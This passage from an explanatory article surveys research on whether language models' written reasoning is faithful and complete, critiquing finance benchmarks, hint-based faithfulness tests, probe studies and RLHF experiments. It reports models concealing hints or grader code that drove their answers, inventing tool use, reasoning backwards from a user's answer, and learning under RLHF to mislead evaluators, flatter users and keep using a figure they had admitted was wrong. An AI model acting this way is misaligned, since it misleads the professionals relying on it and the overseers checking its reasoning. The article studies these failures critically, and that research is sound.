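Some of those definitions are conventions that a competent analyst might not use. The benchmark's formula for turnover days assumes a 360-day year. A model that used 365 days would get every such value wrong by about 1.4% and receive no credit for the whole table, although its reasoning would be sound. Like the clause about meals and travel costs, a question that leaves out the convention has several defensible answers. An adviser should say which definition the figure uses, but the scoring gives no credit for this.

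The scores with the formula are therefore better evidence about reasoning. Even with the formula, Gemini got about one in five single-value questions wrong, though Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. The benchmark *FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests reasoning more directly, because it scores whether a model retrieved the right fields and dates separately from whether its answer was right.

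### How the calculations went wrong

One of the errors in FinIndices looks very much like a response to a surface cue. The task was to find a company's "net income from value changes", a total that includes investment income, changes in fair value and some other gains. The model answered with the line in the accounts labelled "fair value change income", a loss of 245,236 yuan. It left out investment income of 3,136,526 yuan, so it reported a loss instead of the correct gain of about 2.9 million yuan.

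Other errors were much harder to see:

- **Wrong date.** Asked how far a company's net assets had changed from the same date a year earlier, Gemini compared them with the balance at the start of the year, which was in the next column. It answered −3.25% instead of −4.22%.
- **Balance against flow.** A model worked out a company's annual return on assets using the closing balance instead of the average, and answered 1.208% instead of 1.217%.
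- **Wrong owners.** A model calculated tangible assets from the equity of all shareholders instead of the parent company's shareholders alone. It also missed some deductions, and answered 99.8 instead of 97.0, in tens of millions of yuan.
- **Ignored formula.** A model left out a subtraction that the formula in the prompt required, and answered 0.4 instead of 0.5.

The ignored formula is the clearest failure of reasoning in the list, since the model had been told exactly what to do. The return on assets example is the weakest evidence of such a failure, because the two definitions give nearly the same result and an investor would draw the same conclusion from either.

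In another error, the model may have reported the right number for the wrong item. A company's third-quarter gross profit had grown by 58.49%, but the model answered 202.25%. In a worked example elsewhere in Tong and colleagues' paper, 202.25% is the correct value for a different entry in the same company's table, apparently growth in operating profit. Tong and colleagues say instead that the model compared the quarter with the first nine months of the previous year. But nine months of profit would normally exceed one quarter's, so that mistake should have made growth look lower.

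Tong and colleagues also argue that filling in a table reduces a model's capacity to reason. They point out that Gemini calculated a measure correctly when asked for it alone, but got the same measure wrong as part of a table. However, the two calculations concerned different companies, so the second may just have been harder. The overall scores do not show whether the argument is right either. If each table had eight independent values as difficult as the single-value questions, Gemini would have completed only about 16% of tables correctly when given the formula (0.796⁸). It completed 71%, so the table values must have been easier, or their errors must have tended to occur together.

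Some of the answer keys may also be wrong. One worked example adds up a company's selling, administrative and financial expenses over twelve months. The three amounts shown total 3,918.49 (in units of 10,000 yuan), but the key gives 3,606.24, after an "adjustment" that the paper does not calculate. A model that followed the formula would be marked wrong. Gemini's scores suggest that wrong keys are common outside the test set. With formulas, Gemini completed 71% of the expert-checked test tables but only 27% of 143 separate development tables, for which the paper describes no such check.

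### What fine-tuning added

To test whether models could learn the skill, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, on 6,301 worked solutions written by Gemini. Without formulas, its score on single values rose from 47.9% to 56.5%, or about 41 more correct answers. Its score on tables rose from 15.3% to 19.1%, or six more tables out of 157. However, in the paper's main results, the same model scored 12.5% on tables before fine-tuning, so the two baseline scores differ by 2.8 points, almost as much as the 3.8-point gain.

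The improvement on single values is more convincing, but it does not show that the model reasons better. Worked solutions also teach definitions, and a model that had learned only the benchmark's conventions would still improve on questions that don't state them. Scores on five other sets of finance questions rose by 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points, so some of what the model learned was useful beyond the benchmark.

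The researchers work mainly for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models and competes with the other companies whose models were tested. Qwen3.7-Max ranked first when the tables came with the formula but behind Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.5 when they didn't, so the results do not consistently favor Alibaba's own model. An independent replication would still be useful, especially with a corrected answer key.

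### Exam questions with a premise removed

Some FinIndices questions leave out a report that the calculation needs, which makes them missing-premise tests. One asks how much a company's operating cash flow grew in the fourth quarter but supplies only annual figures. The right response is that there is not enough information, because fourth-quarter cash flow is the full year minus the first nine months, and the nine-month figures are missing.

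In *RealFin* (February 2026), Dai, Lin and colleagues built a benchmark around this idea. They collected 1,178 questions in the style of professional finance and accounting exams, in English and Chinese, and produced 842 altered versions meant to lack a necessary premise, such as which accounting standard applies. They report in the abstract "consistent performance drops when key conditions are absent".

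The tables do not support that summary. In English, 13 of the 15 models scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 89.6% on the altered questions and 77.8% on the originals. Only DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored lower. In Chinese, 10 of 14 models scored higher on the altered questions.

The scoring explains this result. Dai and colleagues marked the altered questions against the original answers, although they acknowledge in an appendix that the remaining facts no longer justify those answers. A model would therefore gain the mark by guessing the usual value and lose it by noticing the gap and declining to answer. The prompt also required models to answer with option letters. A change in this score therefore cannot show whether a model noticed that something was missing.

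The score can reward an answer that the question gives no basis for, as happened with a question about a government bond. In the original, the bond's yield is due to fall by 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points). The altered version omits that figure and asks how far the yield will fall, with 10, 20, 25 and 30 as the options. GPT-5.1-mini chose 25 and put its confidence at 85 out of 100. It explained that smaller falls would not be enough and that 30 would be more than enough. Nothing in the question supports either claim, but 25 matched the answer key. When the researchers replaced the option 25 with "None of the above", the model wrote that it could not answer the question, then chose 20.

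Some of the altered questions still seem to include everything needed to answer them. One asks at what level a partnership with pass-through taxation pays tax, and "pass-through" means that only the individual partners pay. Models may have scored higher partly because such questions are easier. On the Chinese sets, GPT-OSS-120B scored 11% on the original questions and 85% on the altered ones. That difference is far too large to be explained by a missing premise, so the two sets probably differ in other ways too.

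Dai and colleagues also ran an answer-removal test on the altered questions and checked whether the models' explanations named the missing premise. Checking the explanations is a better measure than counting answers alone, because a model can choose "None of the above" for a bad reason. GPT-OSS-120B chose it on 89% of the English questions but named the missing premise on only 21%. Fin-R1, a much smaller model trained for financial reasoning, chose it on 84.5% and named the premise on 42.5%.

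Those gaps probably overstate the problem, since a model cannot name a missing premise where none is missing. For three models, the scores on the altered questions and on the answer-removal test are also identical to two decimal places in both languages, so the same results may have been recorded under two headings by mistake. The bond question is good evidence that a model can invent reasons for a guess, but we cannot tell from the benchmark's totals how often this happens.

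### Choosing a company from a list of reports

Investors often weigh many small pieces of news and can easily mistake the amount of good news for the proportion. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, tested this in October 2026 with 36 statements about two companies. The larger company had 16 positive and 8 negative statements, and the smaller had 8 positive and 4 negative, so two-thirds of the news about each was good. Nine models, each run about 100 times, and 100 people then chose one company to invest in.

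If the choice depended only on the proportion of good news, and ties broke evenly, each company would get half the choices. People chose the smaller company 40% of the time and the models 31% on average. The models varied widely:

| Chooser | Chose the smaller company |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37% |
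| People | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43% |
| Llama-8B | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66% |

Mai and colleagues conclude that models tend to see false patterns more strongly than people do, but the evidence from this task is fairly weak. The nine-point gap between people and the average model is less than twice its standard error, and GPT-5.2, the newest model, was slightly closer to an even split than people were. Asking the models to reason step by step narrowed the average gap to six points.

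Choosing the larger company is also easy to defend, because twenty-four reports give a more reliable picture than twelve. A cautious investor could prefer it every time without imagining any pattern. The choice would be poorly justified only if the investor gave the wrong reason, such as that the larger company had twice as much good news, without mentioning that it also had twice as much bad news.

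Control experiments with four of the models address part of this objection. When both companies had the same number of statements and the same proportion of good news, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each chose the originally smaller company 43% of the time. The amount of news therefore influenced GPT-4o's choices in the main test, but it apparently made no difference to GPT-5.2, whose rate was also 43% in that test.

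A more troubling result came from comparing a company that had 8 positive and 4 negative statements with a worse one that had 7 positive and 6 negative. GPT-5.2 chose the worse company 36% of the time, GPT-4o 44% and Llama-3-8B 54%. The amount of evidence was almost equal, so caution does not explain these choices. A model might reasonably have given some statements more weight than others, but counting them would have been enough to favour the better company.

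GPT-5.2 did worse than people on a separate task about ambiguous events, where it treated a suggestive sequence as nearly conclusive. One scenario involved business owners who raised prices after staying in the same place, with no direct evidence that they had agreed to. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant uncertain, people rated the connection between events at 4.34 on average across two scenarios, and GPT-5.2 rated it at 6.24. The model did respond to evidence, since its rating fell to 2.55 when the order of events counted against a connection.

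### Figures that a reader cannot check from the text

Financial news raises a different problem, because a false paragraph can be internally consistent. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, edited 1,826 paragraphs of financial news to change a number, reverse a direction, exaggerate the tone or substitute a different cause. When 14 models had to judge whether a single paragraph was genuine or altered, the best scored 53.6%, compared with about 50% for guessing. When they saw the original alongside the edited version and had to name the type of edit, the best scored 97.7%.

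The contrast is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. In one illustration, revenue growth of 8% becomes 28%. Unless the rest of the paragraph conflicts with the new figure, even a perfect reasoner would have to guess whether it had been changed. The comparison task is also different, since its setup already reveals that someone has edited the text. Jiang and colleagues interpret the low scores as a tendency to accept plausible text, but for many of these paragraphs the only justified answer was "I can't tell", which the task did not allow.

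Some errors suggest reliance on surface cues. One model accepted an invented account of McDonald's earnings written in the style of a Reuters report, although a professional style is poor evidence that a figure is true. It also wrongly rejected a report projecting a fall of nearly 30% in Tesla's earnings, because the report contained no explicit verification. A model that had learned to treat forecasts in general as unreliable would also reject genuine reports.

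A model with web access can look up figures but may find the wrong ones. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, reports such errors from a test in which ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity scored the 35 companies in Spain's main share index each month from April 2025 to January 2026. One model analysed Amadeus IT Group, a Spanish travel-technology company, using the accounts of a different company, Amadeus Fire AG. In another case, a model combined earnings per share for 2025 with a share price from 2024. Even if the arithmetic was correct, the results would not describe any real company or date.

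The paper's taxonomy lists 22 kinds of error, and two are particularly relevant to incomplete justifications. In one, a model read that a company was "overvalued" and inferred that its shares traded at 22 times earnings, turning a vague opinion into a precise figure. In the other, another model acknowledged that its figure for a company's return on equity was wrong, then kept using it. A user who saw the acknowledgement would naturally assume the final score reflected the correction.

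In their taxonomy, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk count it as a mistake to treat a low price relative to earnings as a bad sign, because it can mean that the shares are cheap. But it can also mean that investors expect earnings to fall. Models that ignored the instruction to score low ratios favourably made an error, but an adviser who said only that the shares might be cheap would leave out something the client needs to know.

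Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk give no error rates, because these depend too much on the model and the prompt, and they report that the models improved considerably over the ten months. They also measured the effect of having a person correct the models' mistakes. A portfolio that bought the five highest-scoring shares and bet against the five lowest beat the index by an average of 2.2% a month before correction and 3.0% after it. But the share of correct predictions about which of the 35 companies would beat the index fell from 57.9% to 57.1%. Ten months is too short to distinguish better analysis from luck, and an investor who looked only at the profits would not have known that some of the scores came from the wrong company's accounts.

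## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

An expert could find most of the gaps described so far by checking a justification against the contract, the patient's notes or the accounts. This check cannot establish faithfulness, which *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) defines as how closely the written steps match the reasoning the model actually used.

A justification can be faithful without being complete, and the answer can be right or wrong either way. Suppose a manager asks a model what the Company owes for the ten unapproved trips, and a court would award the employee $4,000.

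| What produced the answer | What the model writes | Right? | Faithful? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase "approved in advance" | $0, because the contract requires advance approval | No | Yes | No |
| The manager's remark that "surely we owe nothing" | $0, after comparing both readings | No | No | Yes |
| Recall of a similar contract | $4,000, after comparing both readings | Yes | No | Yes |
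| A comparison of both readings | $4,000, after comparing both readings | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The model writes the same thing in the last two rows, so nobody could tell them apart from the answer. The difference would matter if the manager then asked about a contract with an unusual clause, where recall is less reliable. When the manager's remark produced the answer, it looks like independent advice but only repeats what the manager said.

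### Planting a hint

Researchers test faithfulness by planting a cue and measuring its influence:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say C.
2. They ask it again with a hint that favours another option, such as a note that a professor believes the answer is A.
3. They keep the cases in which the answer changes to A, since the hint probably caused the change.
4. They check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

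As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that suggested answers and patterns in the example questions could influence a model's answer without being mentioned in its explanation. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

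Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases, almost twice the earlier figure, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit.

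The result also depends on the method used to identify acknowledgements. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method counted any reasoning that contained certain keywords as an acknowledgement and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
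|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is widest for the professor's opinion. The models seem to have mentioned it almost every time, but in nearly half of the cases the judge did not think the reasoning relied on it. A reader would at least know that the model had seen the opinion, and could ask the question again without it.

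### Newer models and the part users see

Anthropic reported in 2025 that its newer models had largely stopped using such hints, which made the test uninformative. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested 30 models in 2026 and reported in *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on* that every Claude model still followed hints. Of these, Claude Fable 5 followed wrong hints most often. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often overall, and they rarely mentioned the hints.

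All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap is an artefact, because a model may correct its own mistake on a second attempt without using the hint. After Redwood Research dropped the questions on which this happened, the gap was still 19 points. One explanation is that a model can find good reasons for a right answer once the hint points to it, but may have nothing except the hint to support a wrong one. Young cites a similar result from 445 logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

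An automated research system ran the Redwood experiments, and the human author was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions. The newest models also provide only a summary of their reasoning, so a hint missing from the summary may have been mentioned in the full version.

Most users read only the final answer, where models acknowledge the hint much less often. In a rough keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that models suppress what they have recognised, but the prompt asked the models only to select an answer, so some of the gap may be due to short replies.

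An example from Redwood Research shows how much can change between the two. An 87-year-old woman in hospital refuses insulin, knowing that she will die without it. She is alert, understands her condition and shows no sign of depression. Code in the prompt indicated that the grader expected the doctors to ask a court to appoint a guardian.

DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought mentioned the code several times and concluded that the woman was competent and the doctors should respect her refusal. Its final answer nevertheless recommended a guardian, citing her isolation, the hospital's possible liability, and cognitive problems that a brief examination might have missed. It did not mention the code. A doctor who read only that answer would see a cautious argument for overriding a competent patient's wishes and would not know that a line of code had probably prompted it.

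Two judge models rated this example differently. Claude Opus 4.8 rated the reasoning as faithful because it mentioned the code that the answer depended on. Claude 3 Opus rated it as unfaithful because it argued against using the code. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, DeepSeek-R1's overall faithfulness rate was close to the 39% that Chen, Benton and colleagues had reported, so the low rates from 2025 may be partly due to the choice of judge.

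*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests overstate unfaithfulness, because an explanation that omits one influence may still describe the others accurately. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* treats a hint as something that makes an answer more likely without appearing in the text, so the written steps may still help produce the answer. This is a fair defence of the steps, but it is less reassuring for the manager, whose remark could push every step towards $0 without appearing in the advice.

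### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In circuit tracing, they work out which internal features influenced which others as the model produced a particular word.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the trace showed it computing the square root of 64, so its written step was faithful. It could not directly compute the cosine of 23,423, and in one attempt it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. Models in the contract tests similarly reported solver results without running a solver.

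In another attempt, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The trace showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5. (The cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians.) When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its written steps to reach the new one. They also suppressed the internal features for "4" and "divide by 5", which made the model less likely to write 0.8.

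This is unusually direct evidence of a justification built to fit a conclusion. But the researchers chose the problem because they already suspected what they would find, and their method captures only part of what happens inside a model. The example shows that models can reason backwards from a user's answer, but it doesn't show how often they do.

A method that needs fewer resources uses a probe, a small program trained to predict something from a model's activations. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes to predict a model's yes-or-no answer before the model had written any reasoning. They used five small models and four tasks, with 500 questions per task to train the probes and another 500 to test them. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.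 Scores were above 0.98 for spotting anachronisms and for judging social behaviour.

Cox and colleagues then altered the activations to push the models towards the opposite answer. One model had correctly called a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw implausible. After the change, it called the sentence plausible and gave the false reason that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the reasons stayed true but no longer supported the answer. The researchers altered the activations throughout the response, including at the final answer, so some of the effect may have come from changing the answer directly rather than an earlier decision. Their method also had little success changing the answers of the one reasoning model they tried.

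Other studies have also found early signals in reasoning models. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes to predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would argue for a hinted answer without acknowledging the hint. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found that before two small reasoning models began their visible reasoning, probes could predict whether they would call an external tool. For a model giving legal advice, such a call could be looking up a statute instead of relying on memory.

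Being able to predict a model's answer does not prove that the model has already settled on it. A doctor's first impression of an easy case usually matches the final diagnosis, even when the doctor checks it properly and would have changed it if a test had come back differently.

### When the model needs the written steps

The evidence for faithfulness is stronger on problems that a model cannot solve immediately. In the experiments by Cox and colleagues, written reasoning helped most with logical deduction, raising the accuracy of one model, Gemma 2 9B, from 65.4% to 89.6%. The probes were also weakest on that task, scoring between 0.69 and 0.88. The models probably worked out many of those answers while writing.

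In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in two large reasoning models. At each point in the reasoning, they compared a probe's prediction of the final answer with what another model could infer from the text so far. On MMLU, where many questions mainly require recall, the probe could often predict the answer near the start, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the text became informative at more similar rates.

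The measure of mismatch between the text and the probe is near zero when the two improve together. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so some of that model's reasoning lagged behind its internal state even on hard questions.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model keeps writing out deliberation after its activations already indicate a confident answer. Performative reasoning can still give good reasons. A lawyer who recognises a standard clause and then explains it step by step does much the same thing. But the explanation can make it seem that the model considered alternatives when it did not.

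The study also found that models backtracked or reconsidered almost only in responses where the probe showed a large shift in the expected answer, so when a model writes that it is having second thoughts, the doubt is probably real.

If the same pattern holds in law, written reasoning would show least about how a model reached its answer when the clause is familiar, and more when a dispute involves several interacting clauses. The danger would arise when a model treats an unusual clause as a familiar one, because it could settle on the usual answer immediately and then write a careful defence of it.

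### What moves a legal judgment

*Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how phrases in a case affected the legal judgments of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers took 100 cases from each of five datasets, and legal experts picked ten phrases in each case. The researchers then hid the phrases in every possible combination, producing 1,024 versions of each case, and estimated how much each phrase or group of phrases raised or lowered the score for a judgment. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers marked which phrases ought to matter.

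The researchers concluded that more than half of the influences they measured were unreasonable, even when the judgment looked correct. In one case, Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, causing a slight injury. Bob hit Charlie with a shovel, and Charlie died. SaulLM, a model trained on legal text, correctly judged that Andy had committed assault. But "with a shovel", which describes what Bob did, raised the score for that judgment by 0.93, about twice as much as "slightly injured" (0.47). By the researchers' measure, only 41.5% of the influence was reasonable.

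That percentage probably exaggerates the problem. The word "death" lowered the same score by 1.04, largely cancelling the effect of "with a shovel", but the measure adds up the size of every effect regardless of direction. A lawyer might also dispute the labels, because Andy and Bob were together in the quarrel and a court could well ask whether Andy shared responsibility for the death.

In another case, when the researchers changed a robbery victim's occupation from judge to volunteer, SaulLM no longer identified a robbery. An explanation of the original verdict that cited the knife and the stolen belongings would have been legally sound, but it would have left out the victim's occupation, which the verdict depended on. This is one case and one small model, and the study did not examine written explanations.

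Belew (2025), in *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM*, studied four much smaller classifiers that recognise sentences in which a court overrules earlier law. Each learned from 2,000 sentences and then classified 400 new ones. All four scored 96–97%, but a method that credits each word with part of the result gave very different totals for different models. Belew warns that the method's results depend on the choice of baseline, and that the study used the default baseline. Belew also cites theoretical work suggesting that such methods may do no better than guessing.

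A harder task in the same study gives better evidence that classifiers with similar scores can use different strategies. The four classifiers picked the correct summary of a court's decision from five options between 62% and 69% of the time, but they often succeeded on different questions. All four were right on 2,623 of the 5,314 questions (49%), while at least one was right on 4,345 (82%).

In a five-day student project, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz examined how a model's written reasoning affects its verdict. They used 92 invented criminal cases and focused on 18 in which the verdict varied between runs. They had the model replace each sentence of its reasoning with a different one and continue from there, then checked whether the verdict changed. Some replacements changed it often, and the most influential sentences usually recalled facts of the case.

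They also interrupted a smaller model after each sentence to see which verdict it favoured. In one case, police had found 47 grams of cocaine, a scale and bags in a man's apartment. The model leaned sharply towards guilty after writing about the quantity and the equipment, then moved back towards neutral after noting his explanation that the scale was for dieting and the bags for food. In some cases, the favoured verdict changed near the end.

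The varying verdicts are evidence that the written reasoning affected the answer. Each run started from the same case and instructions, so the model's internal state before writing should have been essentially the same. Unless the choice of the final word was itself nearly random, the difference must have arisen in the text before it. But the researchers chose these cases because the verdict varied, so the result may not apply to cases where the model always reaches the same verdict.

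### What a professional can infer

People do not reliably report their own reasons either. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that it had mattered. A professional who distrusts a model's account of its reasoning therefore has reason to question a colleague's account too.

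We can still use reasons without knowing whether they are faithful. A judge can decide whether a barrister's argument is sound without knowing how the barrister came to believe it. In the same way, a lawyer can check a model's description of a clause against the text and confirm that the conclusion follows, and a doctor can compare a recommendation with the patient's notes. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) similarly accepts written reasoning as useful communication, but not as a sufficient explanation without further checks.

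A professional should not infer from a list of reasons that nothing else affected the answer, or from a written comparison of two readings that the model was ever likely to choose the one it rejected. A model's failure to mention the user's opinion is especially weak evidence that the opinion had no effect, since models in the hint tests often left such influences out of their final answers.

A professional can run a small version of the hint test by asking the question again in a new conversation, without the opinion or with the opposite one. A change in the answer would suggest the opinion influenced it, whatever reasons the model gave. Answers also vary by chance, so the professional would need to ask several times each way before concluding much from the difference.

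## Why does training produce convincing but incomplete reasons?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining. They then adjust it by rewarding answers that people approve of or that match an answer key. A model could learn at either stage to defend a conclusion without mentioning an interpretation that would defeat it. The benchmarks developers use to decide whether a model has improved could have the same effect.

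### Predicting professional text

Most professional writing gives a conclusion and the reasons for it. A letter to the employee who took ten unapproved trips would probably say that the claim fails because clause 4 requires approval. The lawyer's notes on whether "approved in advance" applies only to meals would stay in the file. If pretraining text contains many more letters than notes, a model that predicts text well will continue "the Company owes nothing because" with one-sided reasons.

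This is only a hypothesis. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on texts that differ in how often they record rejected readings. The nearest evidence is BERT's word-overlap shortcut, which the model learned from examples that mostly fit it and largely lost when McCoy and colleagues added counterexamples to the training data. But those examples were labelled sentence pairs, which are very different from professional documents.

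The evidence that text prediction leads models to invent facts is stronger than the evidence that it leads them to omit alternative readings. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that pretraining would produce errors even if every training document were accurate. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a newly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

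Models can also reach answers without reasoning their way to them. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a small Qwen model that sometimes jumped from a failing derivation straight to the correct answer. They made the model answer with no working and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The correct answer was among them for 33–73% of problems, depending on the benchmark, and for 83% of the problems where it had made such a jump.

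Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised some answers in pretraining, but one of their examples looks more like educated guessing. The problem asks how many whole numbers up to 2024 have a certain property. The model's candidates included 1012, 675, 506 and 1518, which are about a half, a third, a quarter and three-quarters of 2024. The correct answer, 809, is about two-fifths. Either way, the model had a likely answer before it had an argument for it.

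The best objection to the hypothesis about professional text is that much of it discusses alternatives. Judges explain why they rejected a reading, as Brasher did in the insurance case, and medical teaching cases list competing diagnoses. A model that predicts this text well must be able to write justifications both with and without alternatives, so later training may have more influence on which kind users see.

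### Rewarding what people approve

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, but they can't penalize an omission they don't notice. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The other wrote programs, which evaluators had ten minutes to check.

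| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The proportion of correct answers barely changed. After training, the first model defended wrong answers more consistently, sometimes by selectively quoting the passage, so an evaluator who checked the quotations would have found them there. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people much less often, so the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

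These models are old and small, and the time limits were tight. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in small Llama models acting as shopping assistants. When a model had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that it did in 20.9% of cases before preference training and 84.5% after. More than 80% of the trained model's responses received the top satisfaction rating.

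Liang and colleagues also measured paltering, which means misleading people with selected true statements, such as describing an investment fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risks. Paltering is very close to giving a plausible but incomplete justification. It rose by 57.8% in the shopping test but by only about 7.9% in a broader test of 100 kinds of AI assistant. These figures are rough because a model labelled the responses, and people who labelled the same kinds of response agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict.

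Some reward models evidently favour a confident style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and model judges preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and longer ones 60.1% of the time. The preference for length could help, since discussing a second reading takes more words. But *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. A reward model might therefore score a plain "$0" higher than "$0, unless the approval requirement covers only meals".

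Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how such a bias changes behaviour. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives one-sided answers 60% of the time and discusses both readings the other 40%, and the reward multiplies the relative weight of one-sided answers by 1.5. Their share becomes 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or 69%. Doubling the strength of the training squares the factor to 2.25 and raises the share to 77%. If raters preferred answers that discuss both readings, the same process would reduce the one-sided share.

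Their experiments were about sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Publicly available reward models scored agreement above correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, agreement increased on the prompts where it scored higher and decreased on the others.

That result is also the strongest objection to blaming preference training as such, because the training makes a model more candid when the reward favours candour. OpenAI had to correct this kind of mistake in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). Better ratings would help, but they may be hard to collect. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine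 Preferences* (2026) that leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment about harm on 18.6% of prompts.

### Rewarding the right answer

In mathematics and coding, developers can reward a model without using raters, whenever its final answer passes an automatic check. This removes the incentive to persuade people, but a correct answer gets the same reward whether the reasoning behind it is good or bad. In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model answered a question about magnets correctly after mistaking a repelling pair for an attracting one. *AgenticRag-R1* (2026) points out that this kind of reward gives every step equal credit, so the mistake would get as much credit as the sound steps.

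*FAPO* (2025) found flawed reasoning in 20–40% of the attempts that reached a correct answer, across various models. Mang and colleagues sorted 131 examples into six types, two of which closely resemble gaps in professional justifications. In 18 examples, the model relied on an unverified assumption that happened to be true, such as that a triangle was equilateral. In 34, it used an operation without checking that its conditions were met, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero.

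Stronger models made these mistakes too. On a set of 32 hard problems, the reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The rates on ordinary problems are probably lower, because the researchers chose problems that their small model had solved only with unsound reasoning.

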